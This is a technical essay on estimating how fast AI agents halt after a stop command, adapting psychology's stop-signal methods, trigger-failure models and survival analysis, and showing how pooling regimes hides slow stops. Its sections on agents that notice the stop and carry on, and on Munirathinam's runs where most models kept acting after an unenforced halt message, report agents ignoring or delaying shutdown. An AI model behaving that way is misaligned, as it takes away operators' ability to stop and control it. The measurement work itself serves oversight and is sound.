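Hans Colonius, a mathematical psychologist, showed in 1990 how to recover the whole distribution of stop latencies from failed stops. His method compares how many actions happen at each moment in runs with a stop instruction and in runs without one.

Take the agent whose writes fall evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, and suppose half its stops take 0.5 seconds and half take 1.5. The tester does 1,000 runs without a stop and 1,000 with a stop 3 seconds after the step begins. On average, the counts after that moment are:

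| Seconds after the stop | Writes in runs without a stop | Writes in runs with a stop | Stop processes still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1.5 to 7 | 550 | 0 | 0% |

For the first half second, the stop makes no difference, so every stop process must still be running. For the next second, half the usual number of writes get through, so half the stop processes have finished. The last column shows both latencies and how common each is, whereas the integration method would give only their mean of 1 second.

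To write this as a formula, let f_go(x) be the density of ordinary go times at x, meaning the share of writes per second at that moment. Let f_fail(x) be the same density among failed stops only. If the tester sends the stop at d seconds and a share p of stops fail, then writes appear in the runs with a stop at a rate of p × f_fail(d + t) at t seconds after the signal. For a write to appear at that moment, the go process must finish then, and the stop process, whose latency is L, must still be running. If the two processes are independent and the signal doesn't affect the go process, the two probabilities multiply:

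p × f_fail(d + t) = f_go(d + t) × P(L > t)

Dividing by f_go(d + t) gives Colonius's estimator:

P(L > t) = p × f_fail(d + t) / f_go(d + t)

In the example, 300 writes happen before the stop and 100 after it, so p is 0.4. Of those 400 failed stops, 50 fall in the second covered by the middle row, which makes f_fail 0.125. Ordinary writes have a density of 0.1, so the chance that the stop process is still running is 0.4 × 0.125 / 0.1, or 0.5.

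The estimator assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution, so it needs a lot of data. Each point on the curve depends only on writes near that moment, and there are very few in the slow tail. When 1 percent of stop processes are still running, a window a tenth of a second wide contains one write for every 10,000 runs with a stop, so collecting ten such writes would take 100,000 of those runs.

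In simulations reported in *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology*, Matzke (2014) needed more than 250,000 stop trials at each delay to get fairly accurate results from the method. With 200 at each delay, which is closer to what a laboratory could collect, the estimates were inaccurate, especially in the tails. Soltanifar, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Mixture Modelling of Stop Signal Reaction Time Distributions*, also conclude that researchers cannot use the method on real data.

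Like the integration method, the estimator can't distinguish one stop from another if both take effect after the last ordinary write, however many runs the tester collects.

### Assuming a shape for the slow tail

Researchers can manage with far fewer trials if they assume a shape for the distribution. Matzke and four colleagues published a method of this kind in 2013. It uses the ex-Gaussian distribution, which describes a time made up of two independent parts. One part follows the normal bell curve, with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma). The other follows an exponential distribution, so it is usually short and occasionally long, and its mean is τ (tau). The means of the two parts add up, and so do their variances. An exponential time with mean τ has variance τ², so

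mean = μ + τ

variance = σ² + τ²

The two agents that average 5 seconds fit this pattern, with a σ of half a second. The first has a μ of 4 seconds and a τ of 1 second, and the second has a μ of 2 seconds and a τ of 3 seconds. Only the exponential part matters far into the slow tail, where each extra second of τ adds about 4.6 seconds to the 99th percentile if μ stays the same.

The method estimates six parameters, three for the go times and three for the stop latencies, by finding values that make the observed trials probable. Ordinary trials show the go times directly. A failed stop shows the go time and puts a lower limit on the stop latency. If the signal comes at 300 milliseconds and the person presses the key at 500, the stop process must have taken more than 200 milliseconds. The probability of that trial is the density of go times at 500 milliseconds multiplied by the chance that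 a stop takes longer than 200.

A successful stop gives the researcher less information. The person never pressed the key, so the go time is right-censored, and the researcher knows only that it would have been longer than the stop-signal delay (SSD) plus the stop latency. The cut-off is the moment when the stop process finished, which varies from trial to trial and is never observed, unlike the cut-off in a typical study with censored data, such as a medical trial that ends on a fixed date. The method therefore multiplies the density of the stop process finishing at a given moment by the probability that the go process would have taken longer, then integrates over all possible finishing moments to get the probability of a successful stop at that SSD.

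Because the method is Bayesian, it starts with a wide range of plausible values for each parameter and narrows the range as the data come in. The width of the final range shows how uncertain each estimate is.

Matzke tested the method on simulated people with μ = 190, σ = 40 and τ = 50 milliseconds, for a mean latency of 240 milliseconds. With 100,000 stop trials at each of five delays, it recovered all three parameters accurately at every delay, while the integration method's estimates fell as the delay got longer. With only 25 trials at each delay, the average estimate over 100 simulated data sets was still close to the true value.

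A tester has only one data set, however, and 125 stop trials leave a lot of doubt about the tail. The typical uncertainty in τ was 27 milliseconds, more than half its true value. Reducing it to 10 milliseconds took 1,500 stop trials. If τ were 77 instead of 50 and the mean stayed at 240, the 99th percentile would rise from 436 to 528 milliseconds, so a test can estimate the mean latency quite well but the slowest stops poorly.

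Real people were harder to measure than simulated ones. Matzke reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people did one session with stop signals on 20 percent of trials and another with stop signals on 40 percent. The average latency was about the same in both, but the estimated distribution had a longer tail in the first session. This looks like a real example of a difference that the averages alone don't show. For four of the 20 people, however, the 240 stop trials in the first session were too few for a usable estimate. The average curve includes those four, which may account for some of the longer tail.

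The method can also estimate a whole group at once, assuming that each parameter follows a bell curve across the group. In simulations, 25 people with 100 stop trials each were enough for accurate group averages. The method makes individual estimates more stable by pulling extreme ones towards the average. This is a drawback for shutdown, because an agent that really is much slower than the rest of its fleet will appear faster than it is. When the simulated individuals fell into two clusters instead of a bell curve, the estimates of σ and τ were biased, although more trials reduced the bias.

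The assumed shape is a bigger concern for agents than for people. The ex-Gaussian worked well when the simulated times came from a different distribution with a single peak and a tail of slow times. Matzke expects it to fail with two peaks, but calls that "an unlikely scenario" for reaction times. Two peaks are quite likely for an agent that halts in a second while writing text and in two minutes during a tool call. No single ex-Gaussian fits such an agent's halting times, though researchers can combine two, as Soltanifar and colleagues do for trials that follow different events.

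Even if the distribution has a single peak, only one or two of 125 stops would fall beyond the 99th percentile, so an estimate of that percentile depends mostly on the assumption that the tail is exponential. Testers should also be careful when interpreting the parameters, because their psychological meaning is ambiguous even in people, according to *Mixing process and descriptive runners in the race model of response inhibition* (Tanis, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021). Similarly, a large τ would not prove that an agent spends its time waiting for tools.

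### Stops that never start

Every stop signal so far has started a stop process, but suppose the example agent's harness loses one stop in ten and the rest take effect after exactly 1 second. The tester sends stops at 3 seconds. All of the lost stops fail, and 40 percent of the others come too late, so 46 percent fail overall. In runs without a stop, 46 percent of writes have happened by 4.6 seconds, so the integration method gives a latency of 1.6 seconds.

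Colonius's comparison would reveal the lost stops. Starting 1 second after the stop time, the 1,000 runs without a stop contain 600 writes and the 1,000 runs with a stop contain 60. The curve therefore levels off at 60/600, or 10 percent, instead of falling to zero.

Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, added this possibility to the ex-Gaussian method. Their extra parameter, P(TF), is the share of stop trials on which no stop process starts. On those trials the go process runs as though there had been no signal, and on the rest the usual race takes place. The chance that nothing has stopped the go process by t after the signal is then

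P(TF) + (1 − P(TF)) × P(L > t)

where L is now the latency of only those stops that start.

They simulated data with trigger failures on 10 and 20 percent of stop trials and analysed them with and without the new parameter. The new model recovered the true values. The old one underestimated μ and σ and severely overestimated τ, which made the mean stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) far too long. Without a parameter for trigger failures, it could fit a key press long after the signal only as a very slow stop, which lengthened the tail. The integration and mean methods also overestimated SSRT, but by less. A long fitted tail may therefore consist largely of stops that never started.

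When trigger failures occurred on 10 percent of stop trials, 250 stop trials and 750 ordinary trials per person gave adequate estimates. Higher trigger failure rates require more data because the stop process runs on fewer trials. Matzke and colleagues suggest using tracking to set the delay on most stop trials and short fixed delays on the rest, where most failures to stop are trigger failures. When they applied the model to data from healthy people in two earlier studies, they estimated trigger failure rates of 7 and 10 percent.

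Allowing for trigger failures can change the estimated SSRT a great deal. In *Reconsidering electrophysiological markers of response inhibition in light of trigger failures*, Skippen, Fulham and colleagues (2020) estimated an average SSRT of 197 milliseconds in 156 adults by the integration method. The model with trigger failures gave 132 milliseconds and a trigger failure rate of 22 percent. They describe the 22 percent as a share of failed stops, but the model's parameter is a share of all stop trials. Since about half the stops failed, that would mean no stop process started on roughly 45 percent of the failures.

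The integration method's SSRT also correlated more strongly with people's trigger failure rates (0.85) than with the model's estimate of how fast they stopped (0.54). In this sample, the long SSRTs that researchers had been interpreting as slow stopping largely reflected how often people failed to start stopping at all.

An imaging study found a lower average rate but large differences between people. Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), in *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway*, analysed brain scans of 113 healthy adults doing the task. They estimated that trigger failures occurred on 10.5 percent of stop trials on average, with individual rates from 2.5 to 45 percent. The average SSRT was 169 milliseconds. Each person had only 32 stop trials, so the average rate corresponds to three or four failures per person, and the individual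 estimates depend heavily on the model and on data from the rest of the group.

When people stopped successfully, those with more trigger failures had less activity in the subthalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain that helps suppress movement. Activity there was at most weakly related to the SSRT. People with more trigger failures also missed more of the ordinary arrows, which suggests lapses of attention, although Sebastian and colleagues say their study cannot show this directly. People with more trigger failures also tended to stop more slowly, with a correlation of 0.55 between trigger failures and the SSRT.

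All these rates are model estimates, because a record of key presses doesn't show whether a stop process was missing. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* instead recorded people's movements and counted the trials on which a person had enough time to stop but didn't. It found trigger failures on about 1 percent of stop trials, compared with model estimates of 4 to 18 percent in ordinary key-press tasks. The model's estimate for the movement task was also close to zero, so the difference probably comes more from the task than from the counting method. Because rates differ this much between tasks, no single human rate is a sensible benchmark for agents.

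### Agents that notice the stop and carry on

An agent that never notices the stop message has clearly had a trigger failure. The term fits less obviously when an agent mentions the message and carries on anyway, as some of Munirathinam's did. The formula treats both cases the same way, because no stop process races against the step and the write happens when it would have without a message. Sebastian and colleagues also define trigger failures broadly enough to include people who detect the signal but don't turn it into a command to stop.

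Researchers usually explain trigger failures in people as lapses of attention. That explanation fits much less well when an agent acknowledges the message, because the agent has evidently read it. Making the message more prominent might help an agent that missed it, but would do little for one that has decided to finish the job.

Deciding to continue may also break the model's assumption that trigger failures are equally likely at every delay. In the SWE-bench recordings, non-compliance was more common near the end of the task. If the same is true within a single step, a tester who estimates the trigger failure rate from early stops will underestimate how often the agent ignores late ones.

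An agent that agrees to stop once it has saved a file has a slow stop process. If it halts 40 seconds after the message, its latency is 40 seconds. With transcripts, the tester can distinguish this agent from one that missed the message and one that declined to stop, which isn't possible with only a record of key presses. The tester should count these cases separately and use a single trigger failure rate only when transcripts are unavailable.

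### Timing halts when some runs never halt

If the log shows when the agent halted, the tester can estimate the distribution of halting times without a race model or an assumed shape. Runs that never halt are harder to handle.

Suppose a tester sends a stop in ten runs. Seven halt, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The other three keep running until they finish their tasks, 4, 6 and 10 seconds after the stop. If the tester drops those three, the median latency is 2 seconds and every remaining run has halted by 8 seconds. Dropping them makes the agent look better than it is, because they are the runs in which the stop didn't work.

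The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, includes all ten runs. It treats the three as right-censored, meaning each counts as still running until its task ends and then leaves the calculation. Each time a run halts, the method calculates the share of runs still under observation that halted at that moment.

| Seconds after the stop | Runs under observation | Runs that halt | Estimated share still running afterwards |
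|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 18.75% |

At 1 second, 8 of the 10 runs continue, so the estimated share still running is 80 percent. At 2 seconds, 6 of those 8 continue, which lowers the share to 80 percent × 6/8 = 60 percent. One more run halts at 3 seconds, lowering it to 50 percent. Another finishes its task at 4 seconds, leaving four under observation. When one of those four halts at 5 seconds, the share falls to 50 percent × 3/4 = 37.5 percent. In general, if h of the n runs under observation halt at a given time, the method multiplies the previous share by 1 − h/n. The median latency is now 3 seconds instead of 2, and the estimated share still running after 8 seconds is 19 percent instead of zero.

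The 19 percent figure assumes, as Kaplan-Meier does, that runs that leave the calculation would have gone on to halt at the same rate as the runs that stayed. This is reasonable when a run leaves for a reason unrelated to how the agent responds to the stop, such as a time limit set in advance. The 80-step cap in *Knowing When to Stop* was such a limit.

Finishing the task is different, because an agent that ignores stops will always drop out of the calculation by finishing. The three that finished may have been slow to halt, or they might never have halted. The message might also make an agent hurry and finish early. The assumption also fails in Yue's case, since she ended the observation early because the agent was slow to stop.

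The tester can check how much the assumption matters by trying both extremes. If the runs that finished at 4 and 6 seconds would otherwise have halted before 8 seconds, only one run in ten would still be going at 8 seconds. If none of the three would ever have halted, three in ten would be. The median is 3 seconds in either case, so the assumption affects only the tail.

The length of the task can also change the estimate. Suppose the three finishers were all ignoring the stop, and their tasks had been ten times as long. They would have stayed under observation until 40, 60 and 100 seconds, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of runs still going after 8 seconds would be 30 percent instead of 19 percent. The agent would be equally obedient in both cases, but when tasks are short, runs that ignore the stop finish and leave observation early, which lowers the estimate.

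The share of runs that never halted, 3 in 10, should therefore be reported separately, next to the curve. Calculating it requires no assumption about what the agent would have done later. It may also matter more to the operator, because the stop may have been meant to keep the agent from finishing the task. If Yue's agent had emptied the inbox and then gone idle, the Kaplan-Meier data would have shown only that the observation ended.

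With ten runs, the 95 percent interval for that share runs from 7 to 65 percent. But if the agent does ignore 30 percent of stops, its stop latency has no 99th percentile, however quickly it halts the rest of the time.

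## What pooling across regimes does to the estimate

A tester who has collected stops in several regimes can analyse each regime separately or pool all the trials into one estimate. Pooling gives a single figure, and a rare regime may have too few trials to analyse alone. The pooled estimate can understate the slow stops, depending on what the tester computes and how many trials come from each regime.

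An imaginary agent has two regimes. Ninety percent of stop commands arrive while it is writing text, and it halts in 1 second on average. The other 10 percent arrive during tool calls, and it halts in 60 seconds on average. Latencies within each regime are exponentially distributed.

### The full distribution

If the tester's trials split 90 to 10, as the operator's stops do, the pooled latencies describe the operator's stops accurately. Their percentiles, in seconds, are:

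| Percentile | Writing text | Tool calls | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.7 | 42 | 0.8 |
| 90th | 2.3 | 138 | 4.8 |
| 95th | 3.0 | 180 | 42 |
| 99th | 4.6 | 276 | 138 |

By 138 seconds, practically all the stops sent during writing have taken effect, and so have 90 percent of those sent during tool calls. Writing accounts for 90 percent of the stops and tool calls for 10 percent, so the pooled 99th percentile is 138 seconds (0.9 × 100 percent + 0.1 × 90 percent = 99 percent). For tool calls alone, 138 seconds is only the 90th percentile, so one in ten stops sent while the agent is running a tool will take longer than an operator relying on the pooled figure expects.

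A real test would only approximate these true values. With 300 trials, the pooled 99th percentile would fall between about 75 and 200 seconds in 95 percent of tests.

In every row, the pooled figure lies between the figures for the two regimes. This holds for any percentile and any number of regimes. To prove it, let F₁(t) be the share of stops in the first regime that have taken effect by t seconds, and let w₁ be that regime's share of all stops, with F₂, w₂ and so on for the others. The pooled share is a weighted average:

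F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

The p-th percentile is the earliest time by which at least p percent of stops have taken effect. If M is the latest of the regimes' p-th percentiles, then at least p percent of the stops in every regime have taken effect by M. The pooled share is a weighted average of the regimes' shares, so it is also at least p percent by M, and the pooled percentile can't be later than M.

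The pooled percentile can't be earlier than m, the earliest of the regimes' percentiles. At any moment before m, every regime is still below p percent, so their average is too.

Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Minimum Wasserstein Distance Estimator under Finite Location-scale Mixtures*, prove the same result for continuous distributions. They use it to narrow the numerical search for a mixture's percentile.

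A pooled percentile can equal the same percentile for the slowest regime but never exceed it. A tester who uses the pooled figure to judge the slowest regime will either be right or make the agent look faster than it is in that regime.

The error grows as the slow regime gets rarer. If only 2 percent of stops arrived during tool calls, the pooled 99th percentile would be 42 seconds, which is the median for stops during tool calls. At half a percent, it would be 5.2 seconds. Even if no stop during a tool call ever took effect, it would rise only to 5.3 seconds, which would still look excellent.

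Real latencies may also cluster at exact values, for instance when every stop has to wait for a tool's time limit. *Quantile of a Mixture* (Bernard and Vanduffel, 2014) gives an exact formula for the percentiles of a two-part mixture, and the formula covers such clusters. It was developed for financial risk.

When the pooled distribution has jumps, a small change in the regimes' shares can change a percentile by a large amount. Suppose stops take 1 second during writing and 60 seconds during tool calls. The pooled 90th percentile is 1 second if 10 percent of stops arrive during tool calls, but 60 seconds if 11 percent do. A tester who reported only the 90th percentile could miss the slow regime, while a plot of the whole distribution would show it in both cases.

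### One mean or one fitted curve

The first agent's mean latency is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 seconds. This is correct but describes the agent's stops poorly, since only 1.3 percent of them take between 5 and 10 seconds. Tool calls contribute 6 of the 6.9 seconds.

A worse error occurs if the tester uses the mean to estimate how slow the slowest stops are. Suppose the tester assumes that all the latencies come from one exponential distribution and fits it in the standard way, by giving it the same mean as the data. The fitted distribution has a 99th percentile of 6.9 × ln 100, or 32 seconds, which is less than a quarter of the true 138. It also implies that 1 stop in 6,000 takes longer than a minute, when the true figure is 1 in 27.

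For short deadlines, the same curve is too pessimistic. It predicts that 23 percent of stops will miss a 10-second deadline, but only 8.5 percent do. For deadlines longer than about 18 seconds, it understates the misses. A tester who checked the curve only against a 10-second deadline might conclude that it was a cautious estimate and trust it for longer deadlines.

Comparing the curve with the slowest trials would reveal the problem. In 300 trials, about 11 stops should take longer than a minute, but the curve predicts only 0.05 such stops.

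More flexible curves may do better than the exponential, but the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the latencies follow a bell curve, still puts the 99th percentile much too low. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation as the agent's latencies gives 82 seconds. The standard fit, which matches the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms instead, gives 53 seconds. Both are closer to 138 than the exponential's 32.

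The ex-Gaussian distribution can't fit this agent's latencies either. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Soltanifar and colleagues' formula for the skewness of the ex-Gaussian never exceeds 2, but the agent's latencies have a skewness of 6.6. A curve made of two exponentials would have the right shape, and with enough trials it would recover the true percentiles.

### The wrong mix of trials

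A pooled distribution can also be wrong because the tester's trials and the operator's stops have different mixes of regimes. In the earlier example of an agent with 2-second and 120-second steps, 10 percent of stops fell in the long steps when the tester picked steps at random, and 87 percent did when the stops came at random moments.

In the next table, the latencies of the writing and tool-call regimes stay the same, and only the share of stops that arrive during tool calls changes. Times are in seconds.

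| Share of stops during tool calls | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6.9 | 138 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 31 | 235 |
| 87% | 33 | 52 | 268 |

If the tester's share is 10 percent and the operator's is 87 percent, the tester reports a median of 0.8 seconds, while half of the operator's stops take more than 33 seconds. The tester's 99th percentile is also too low, at 138 seconds instead of the operator's 268. Running more trials with the same mix would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

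Pooling can also overestimate latency. A tester who wants good data on both regimes might run 299 trials in each. Pooling those 598 latencies without adjustment gives the 50 percent row, with a 99th percentile of 235 seconds. That is more than a minute and a half too high for an operator who sends only 10 percent of stops during tool calls.

If the log records the regime of each trial, the tester can correct the mix by weighting the trials. Each trial's weight is its regime's share of the operator's stops divided by that regime's share of the trials. Suppose a test has 270 trials during writing and 30 during tool calls, but 87 percent of the operator's stops come during tool calls. Each tool-call trial then counts 0.87/0.10 = 8.7 times, and each writing trial counts 0.13/0.90 ≈ 0.14 times.

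The weights correct the mix but add no information about tool calls. After weighting, each of the 30 tool-call trials represents 2.9 percent of all stops, so the estimated 99th percentile is the slowest halt time among the 30. In 71 percent of such tests, this estimate would be below the true value of 268 seconds.

### Slow stops that all fail

Pooling can also give a misleading estimate when the tester has no log of halts and uses the integration method, because very different agents can have the same share of failed stops.

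A second imaginary agent makes irreversible writes at times spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds after a step begins. The tester sends every stop 3 seconds into a step. The agent takes 1 second to halt in one regime, which gets 90 percent of the stops, and 7 seconds in the other.

The quick stops take effect at 4 seconds, when 40 percent of the writes have already happened. The slow stops take effect at 10 seconds, too late to prevent any write, so they all fail. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 40 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent = 46 percent. In runs without a stop, 46 percent of the writes have happened by 4.6 seconds, so the method gives a latency of 1.6 seconds. This matches the true mean of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 seconds.

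In effect, the method counts every latency longer than 7 seconds as 7 seconds. If the slow stops took an hour, they would still all fail, so the share of failures would stay at 46 percent and the estimate at 1.6 seconds, but the true mean would be six minutes.

A stop that never starts has the same effect on the estimate as one that takes an hour, so the harness that lost one stop in ten also had an estimated latency of 1.6 seconds. An agent that always took exactly 1.6 seconds to stop would get the same estimate. Matzke and colleagues warn that researchers who overlook trigger failures may find a difference in speed between two groups where there is none, or miss a real one because a difference in trigger failures cancels it out.

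The usual checks do not catch the problem. The failure share of 46 percent is well within the recommended range of 25 to 75 percent. The writes that get through take 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for ordinary writes, so failed stops are faster than ordinary trials, as the race model requires.

Changing the stop-signal delay (SSD) can reveal pooling across regimes. If the slow stops take an hour, the estimated latency is 1.9 seconds for stops sent at the start of the step, 1.6 for stops sent at 3 seconds and 1.3 for stops sent at 6. For the agent that always takes 1.6 seconds to stop, all three estimates are 1.6. The estimate falls by a tenth of a second for each second of delay because a tenth of the stops finish after the last write. But even if the tester knew the go times exactly, they would need about 800 stops at each of the two extreme delays for an 80 percent chance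 of detecting the difference between 1.9 and 1.3.

### When the go times differ too

The second agent's regimes differed only in how long the stops took. In practice, a regime with slow stops may also have longer steps. Pooling the go times then causes an error even when no stop outlasts the last write.

A third imaginary agent has short and long steps, and the tester sends every stop 2 seconds after a step begins. On 90 percent of trials, the step is short, its write time is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4 seconds, and stopping takes 1 second. On the other 10 percent, the step is long, its write time is uniformly distributed between 0 and 40 seconds, and stopping takes 20 seconds.

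In short steps, stops take effect at 3 seconds and 75 percent of them fail. In long steps, they take effect at 22 seconds and 55 percent fail. When applied to each regime separately, the integration method gives the right latency, which is 1 second for short steps and 20 seconds for long steps. The weighted mean of these two latencies is 2.9 seconds.

When the tester pools the trials, 73 percent of stops fail. In the pooled control runs, 73 percent of the writes have happened by 3.2 seconds, so the estimated latency is 1.2 seconds, less than half the true mean.

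The estimate is too low because the writes in long steps are so spread out. One more second of latency lets through another 25 percent of the writes in short steps but only 2.5 percent of those in long steps. After accounting for how common each kind of step is, this adds 22.5 percentage points to the overall share of failures in the first case and a quarter of a point in the second. The pooled estimate is an average of the two latencies weighted by these numbers, so long steps count for 1.1 percent of it, although they make up 10 percent of trials:

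(22.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 20) / 22.75 = 1.2 seconds

Even if no stop in a long step ever took effect, the estimate would rise only to 1.4 seconds.

The bias can also go the other way. If the two kinds of step are equally common, and stops take 2 seconds in short steps and 1 second in long ones, the true mean is 1.5 seconds. But short steps get 91 percent of the weight in the pooled estimate, which is 1.9 seconds. In both cases, the estimate gives too much weight to the regime whose writes happen close together. If an agent is slow to stop because it is waiting for long tool calls of widely varying length, the bias will probably make it look faster than it is.

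The pooled data can again pass the usual checks. In the second version, 54 percent of stops fail overall, which looks ideal. But every stop fails in short steps and only 7.5 percent fail in long steps, so neither regime meets the 25 to 75 percent rule. In their consensus guide, Verbruggen and colleagues ask researchers to report the share of failures, the average SSD and the reaction times separately for each condition. A tester who did the same for each regime would notice the problem.

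Pooling can give the wrong answer even when both regimes have the same latency. Suppose stops always take 1 second, and two equally common regimes have writes spread evenly over 4 and 8 seconds. The tester runs a separate tracking procedure for each regime, and the stop-signal delays settle at 1 and 3 seconds, where half the stops fail. Each regime then gives the correct latency of 1 second. But if the tester pools the results, the mean delay is 2 seconds and half the writes have happened by 2.7 seconds, which gives a latency of 0.7 seconds. If the second regime's writes were spread over 40 seconds, the pooled estimate would be −6.4 seconds, an impossible value that would alert the tester to the error.

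A milder version of this error can occur in tests on people who slow down during a session. In 2013, Verbruggen and colleagues simulated sessions of 240 trials in which the main part of each person's reaction time rose to 2.5 times its starting value, while stopping times did not slow. The integration method underestimated the stopping time by an average of 14 milliseconds when applied to the whole session. Applying it to four blocks of 60 trials and averaging the results reduced the error to 2 milliseconds. When the rise was only to 1.5 times the starting value, both versions were accurate to within about a millisecond on average.

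Fitting one curve to pooled trials can also give a mean outside the range of the groups' means. Soltanifar and colleagues found this when they fitted two kinds of human trial together and then separately.

### A pooled rate from real agents

Munirathinam tested whether agents running on six models would obey a halt message that the harness did not enforce. They stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23 percent, with a reported 95 percent interval of 16 to 32 percent. This pooled figure conceals large differences between the models, and pooling across operating regimes can conceal differences in the same way.

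| Model | Runs that stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| The other five models together | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| All six | 28 of 120 | 23% |

Munirathinam gives the breakdown alongside the total and says compliance depends strongly on the model. Quoting only the 23 percent would make Gemini look unreliable and the other five models look almost three times as likely to stop as they were. The 8 percent for those five also pools different results.

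The 23 percent also depends on the decision to run each model 20 times, which made Gemini one sixth of the sample. If half of a company's agents ran on Gemini and the rest were split evenly among the other five models, the same results would imply a stopping rate of 54 percent. Without Gemini, the rate would be 8 percent. The interval of 16 to 32 percent contains neither figure because it reflects only chance variation in 120 runs with this mix.

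The choice of which runs to include can also change the pooled rate. In the separate test where agents saw a message at login that the server was off limits, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 pooled runs, or 82.5 percent. Munirathinam left out a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, because in 17 of its 20 runs it produced garbled output and never registered the message. It did not withdraw in any of the other three. Including those three runs would lower the pooled rate to 80 percent, and including all 20 would lower it to 66 percent.

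The average number of actions after the halt message has the same weakness as the stopping rate. It was 1.6 over all 120 runs, but Gemini took no further actions in any of its runs, so the other five models averaged almost 2.

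## Separating the regimes in the data

A tester who suspects that pooling the trials hides a slow regime can split them by regime if the log records it for each stop. Otherwise, the tester can divide the session into periods or use a statistical model to look for groups in the latencies. Psychologists have tried all three methods on human data, and splitting introduces errors of its own.

### Splitting by label

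People respond faster after an ordinary "go" trial than after a stop trial, so the stops in one session may belong to two regimes. Soltanifar and colleagues used data from an experiment at a Toronto science museum, where more than 16,000 visitors aged 6 to 19 had done the stop-signal task. They randomly selected 44 people from those who had at least ten stop trials directly after another stop trial. Each had done 96 trials, 24 of them with a stop signal. On average, about 14 of these stop trials followed a go trial and 10 followed another stop trial.

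For each person, the researchers fitted an ex-Gaussian distribution to the stopping times three times: once using all the trials, once using only those after a go trial and once using only those after a stop trial. They then combined the last two curves into a mixture, weighting each by its share of the stops. The averages over the 44 people, in milliseconds, were:

| Fitted to | Mean stopping time | Standard deviation |
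|---|---|---|
| All trials, one curve | 197 | 158 |
| Trials after a go trial | 265 | 218 |
| Trials after a stop trial | 254 | 213 |
| The two curves combined | 261 | 229 |

The mixture's mean was 64 milliseconds longer than the single curve's, with a 95 percent interval of 57 to 70. The mixture was also more variable and more skewed.

For 42 of the 44 people, a statistical test found the mixture larger in stochastic order, meaning that it has at least as high a chance of missing any given deadline. This is a stronger claim than having a longer mean, because a distribution with a longer mean could still miss some deadlines less often. The test is not very sensitive in the tails, as Soltanifar and colleagues point out, so it provides little evidence about the slowest stops.

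The difference could be large in the slow tail. An earlier draft by Soltanifar and colleagues lists the average fitted values of μ, σ and τ. Curves with those values have a 99th percentile of about 635 milliseconds for the single fit and about 855 for the mixture. If the same happened with an agent, a tester who fitted one curve would underestimate the 99th percentile by about a quarter.

### Is the difference real?

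These means can't all be right. If 14 stops average 265 milliseconds and the other 10 average 254, all 24 average about 260, not 197. Either the mean from the single curve is too low or the means from the separate curves are too high.

Soltanifar and colleagues favour the first explanation and recommend the mixture. Pooling can bias an estimate downwards when go times differ between regimes, and some of their other work supports this. In *A Time Series-based Point Estimation of Stop Signal Reaction Times*, Soltanifar, Knight and colleagues describe a weighted estimate that applies the integration method to the two kinds of stop separately and averages the results. In their earlier research, this estimate was more than 5 milliseconds longer than the usual one in both real and simulated data.

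The differences they report for a similar sample of 44 young people imply a gap of about 14 milliseconds. In their simulations, where go times averaged 330 milliseconds after a go trial and 480 after a stop trial, the gap was about 4 milliseconds with 96 trials per person and 6 with 960. The gap didn't shrink with more trials, so a shortage of data can't explain it. But 14 milliseconds is far less than 64, so something else probably contributes to the larger gap.

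The way Soltanifar and colleagues fitted the ex-Gaussian may be responsible. They started with flat priors, treating every value of μ, σ and τ from 10 to 2,000 milliseconds as equally likely before seeing any data. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but ten stops are too few to rule out some very long values, which pull the average estimate up.

A simpler case shows how splitting alone could raise the estimates. Suppose a researcher could observe stopping times directly, and the times followed an exponential distribution with a true mean of 100 milliseconds. With a flat prior on the mean, the Bayesian estimate from n stops is their average multiplied by n/(n − 2). For 24 stops, the estimate would average 109 milliseconds. If the researcher divided the same stops at random into groups of 14 and 10, the estimates would average 117 and 125 milliseconds.

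That is a gap of about 10 percent, compared with 32 percent in the real data. However, researchers can't observe people's stopping times, so each stop trial contains less information than in this example, and the prior could have a stronger effect.

Other results suggest that the estimates from the separate groups are unreliable. The two groups' means differed by only 11 milliseconds on average, which could easily be chance, but the two estimates for the same person typically differed by about 137 milliseconds in either direction. Soltanifar and colleagues also found that a person's mean after stop trials rose by only 0.53 milliseconds for each extra millisecond in their mean after go trials. They take this as evidence that the previous trial matters, because identical regimes should give a slope of 1. But noisy estimates would flatten the slope even if the regimes were identical.

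### Shuffling the labels

A researcher could shuffle the labels to find out how much of the gap comes from splitting the data. Within each person's data, the researcher would randomly label the stop trials "after go" or "after stop", keeping 14 of one and 10 of the other, and do the same with the ordinary trials. They would then refit both groups with the same priors, combine the curves and compare the result with the single fit. Repeating this 200 times would show how large a gap to expect when the labels are random.

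If the shuffled gap averaged 64 milliseconds, the previous trial would explain none of the original result. If it averaged 50, the labels could account for about 14 milliseconds, which would match the estimate from the integration method. If it averaged zero, the original conclusion would look much stronger. Soltanifar and colleagues did not run this check, so the suspicion that splitting inflated their estimates rests on inference from the small groups and wide priors. The check would take 17,600 fits, compared with the original 132.

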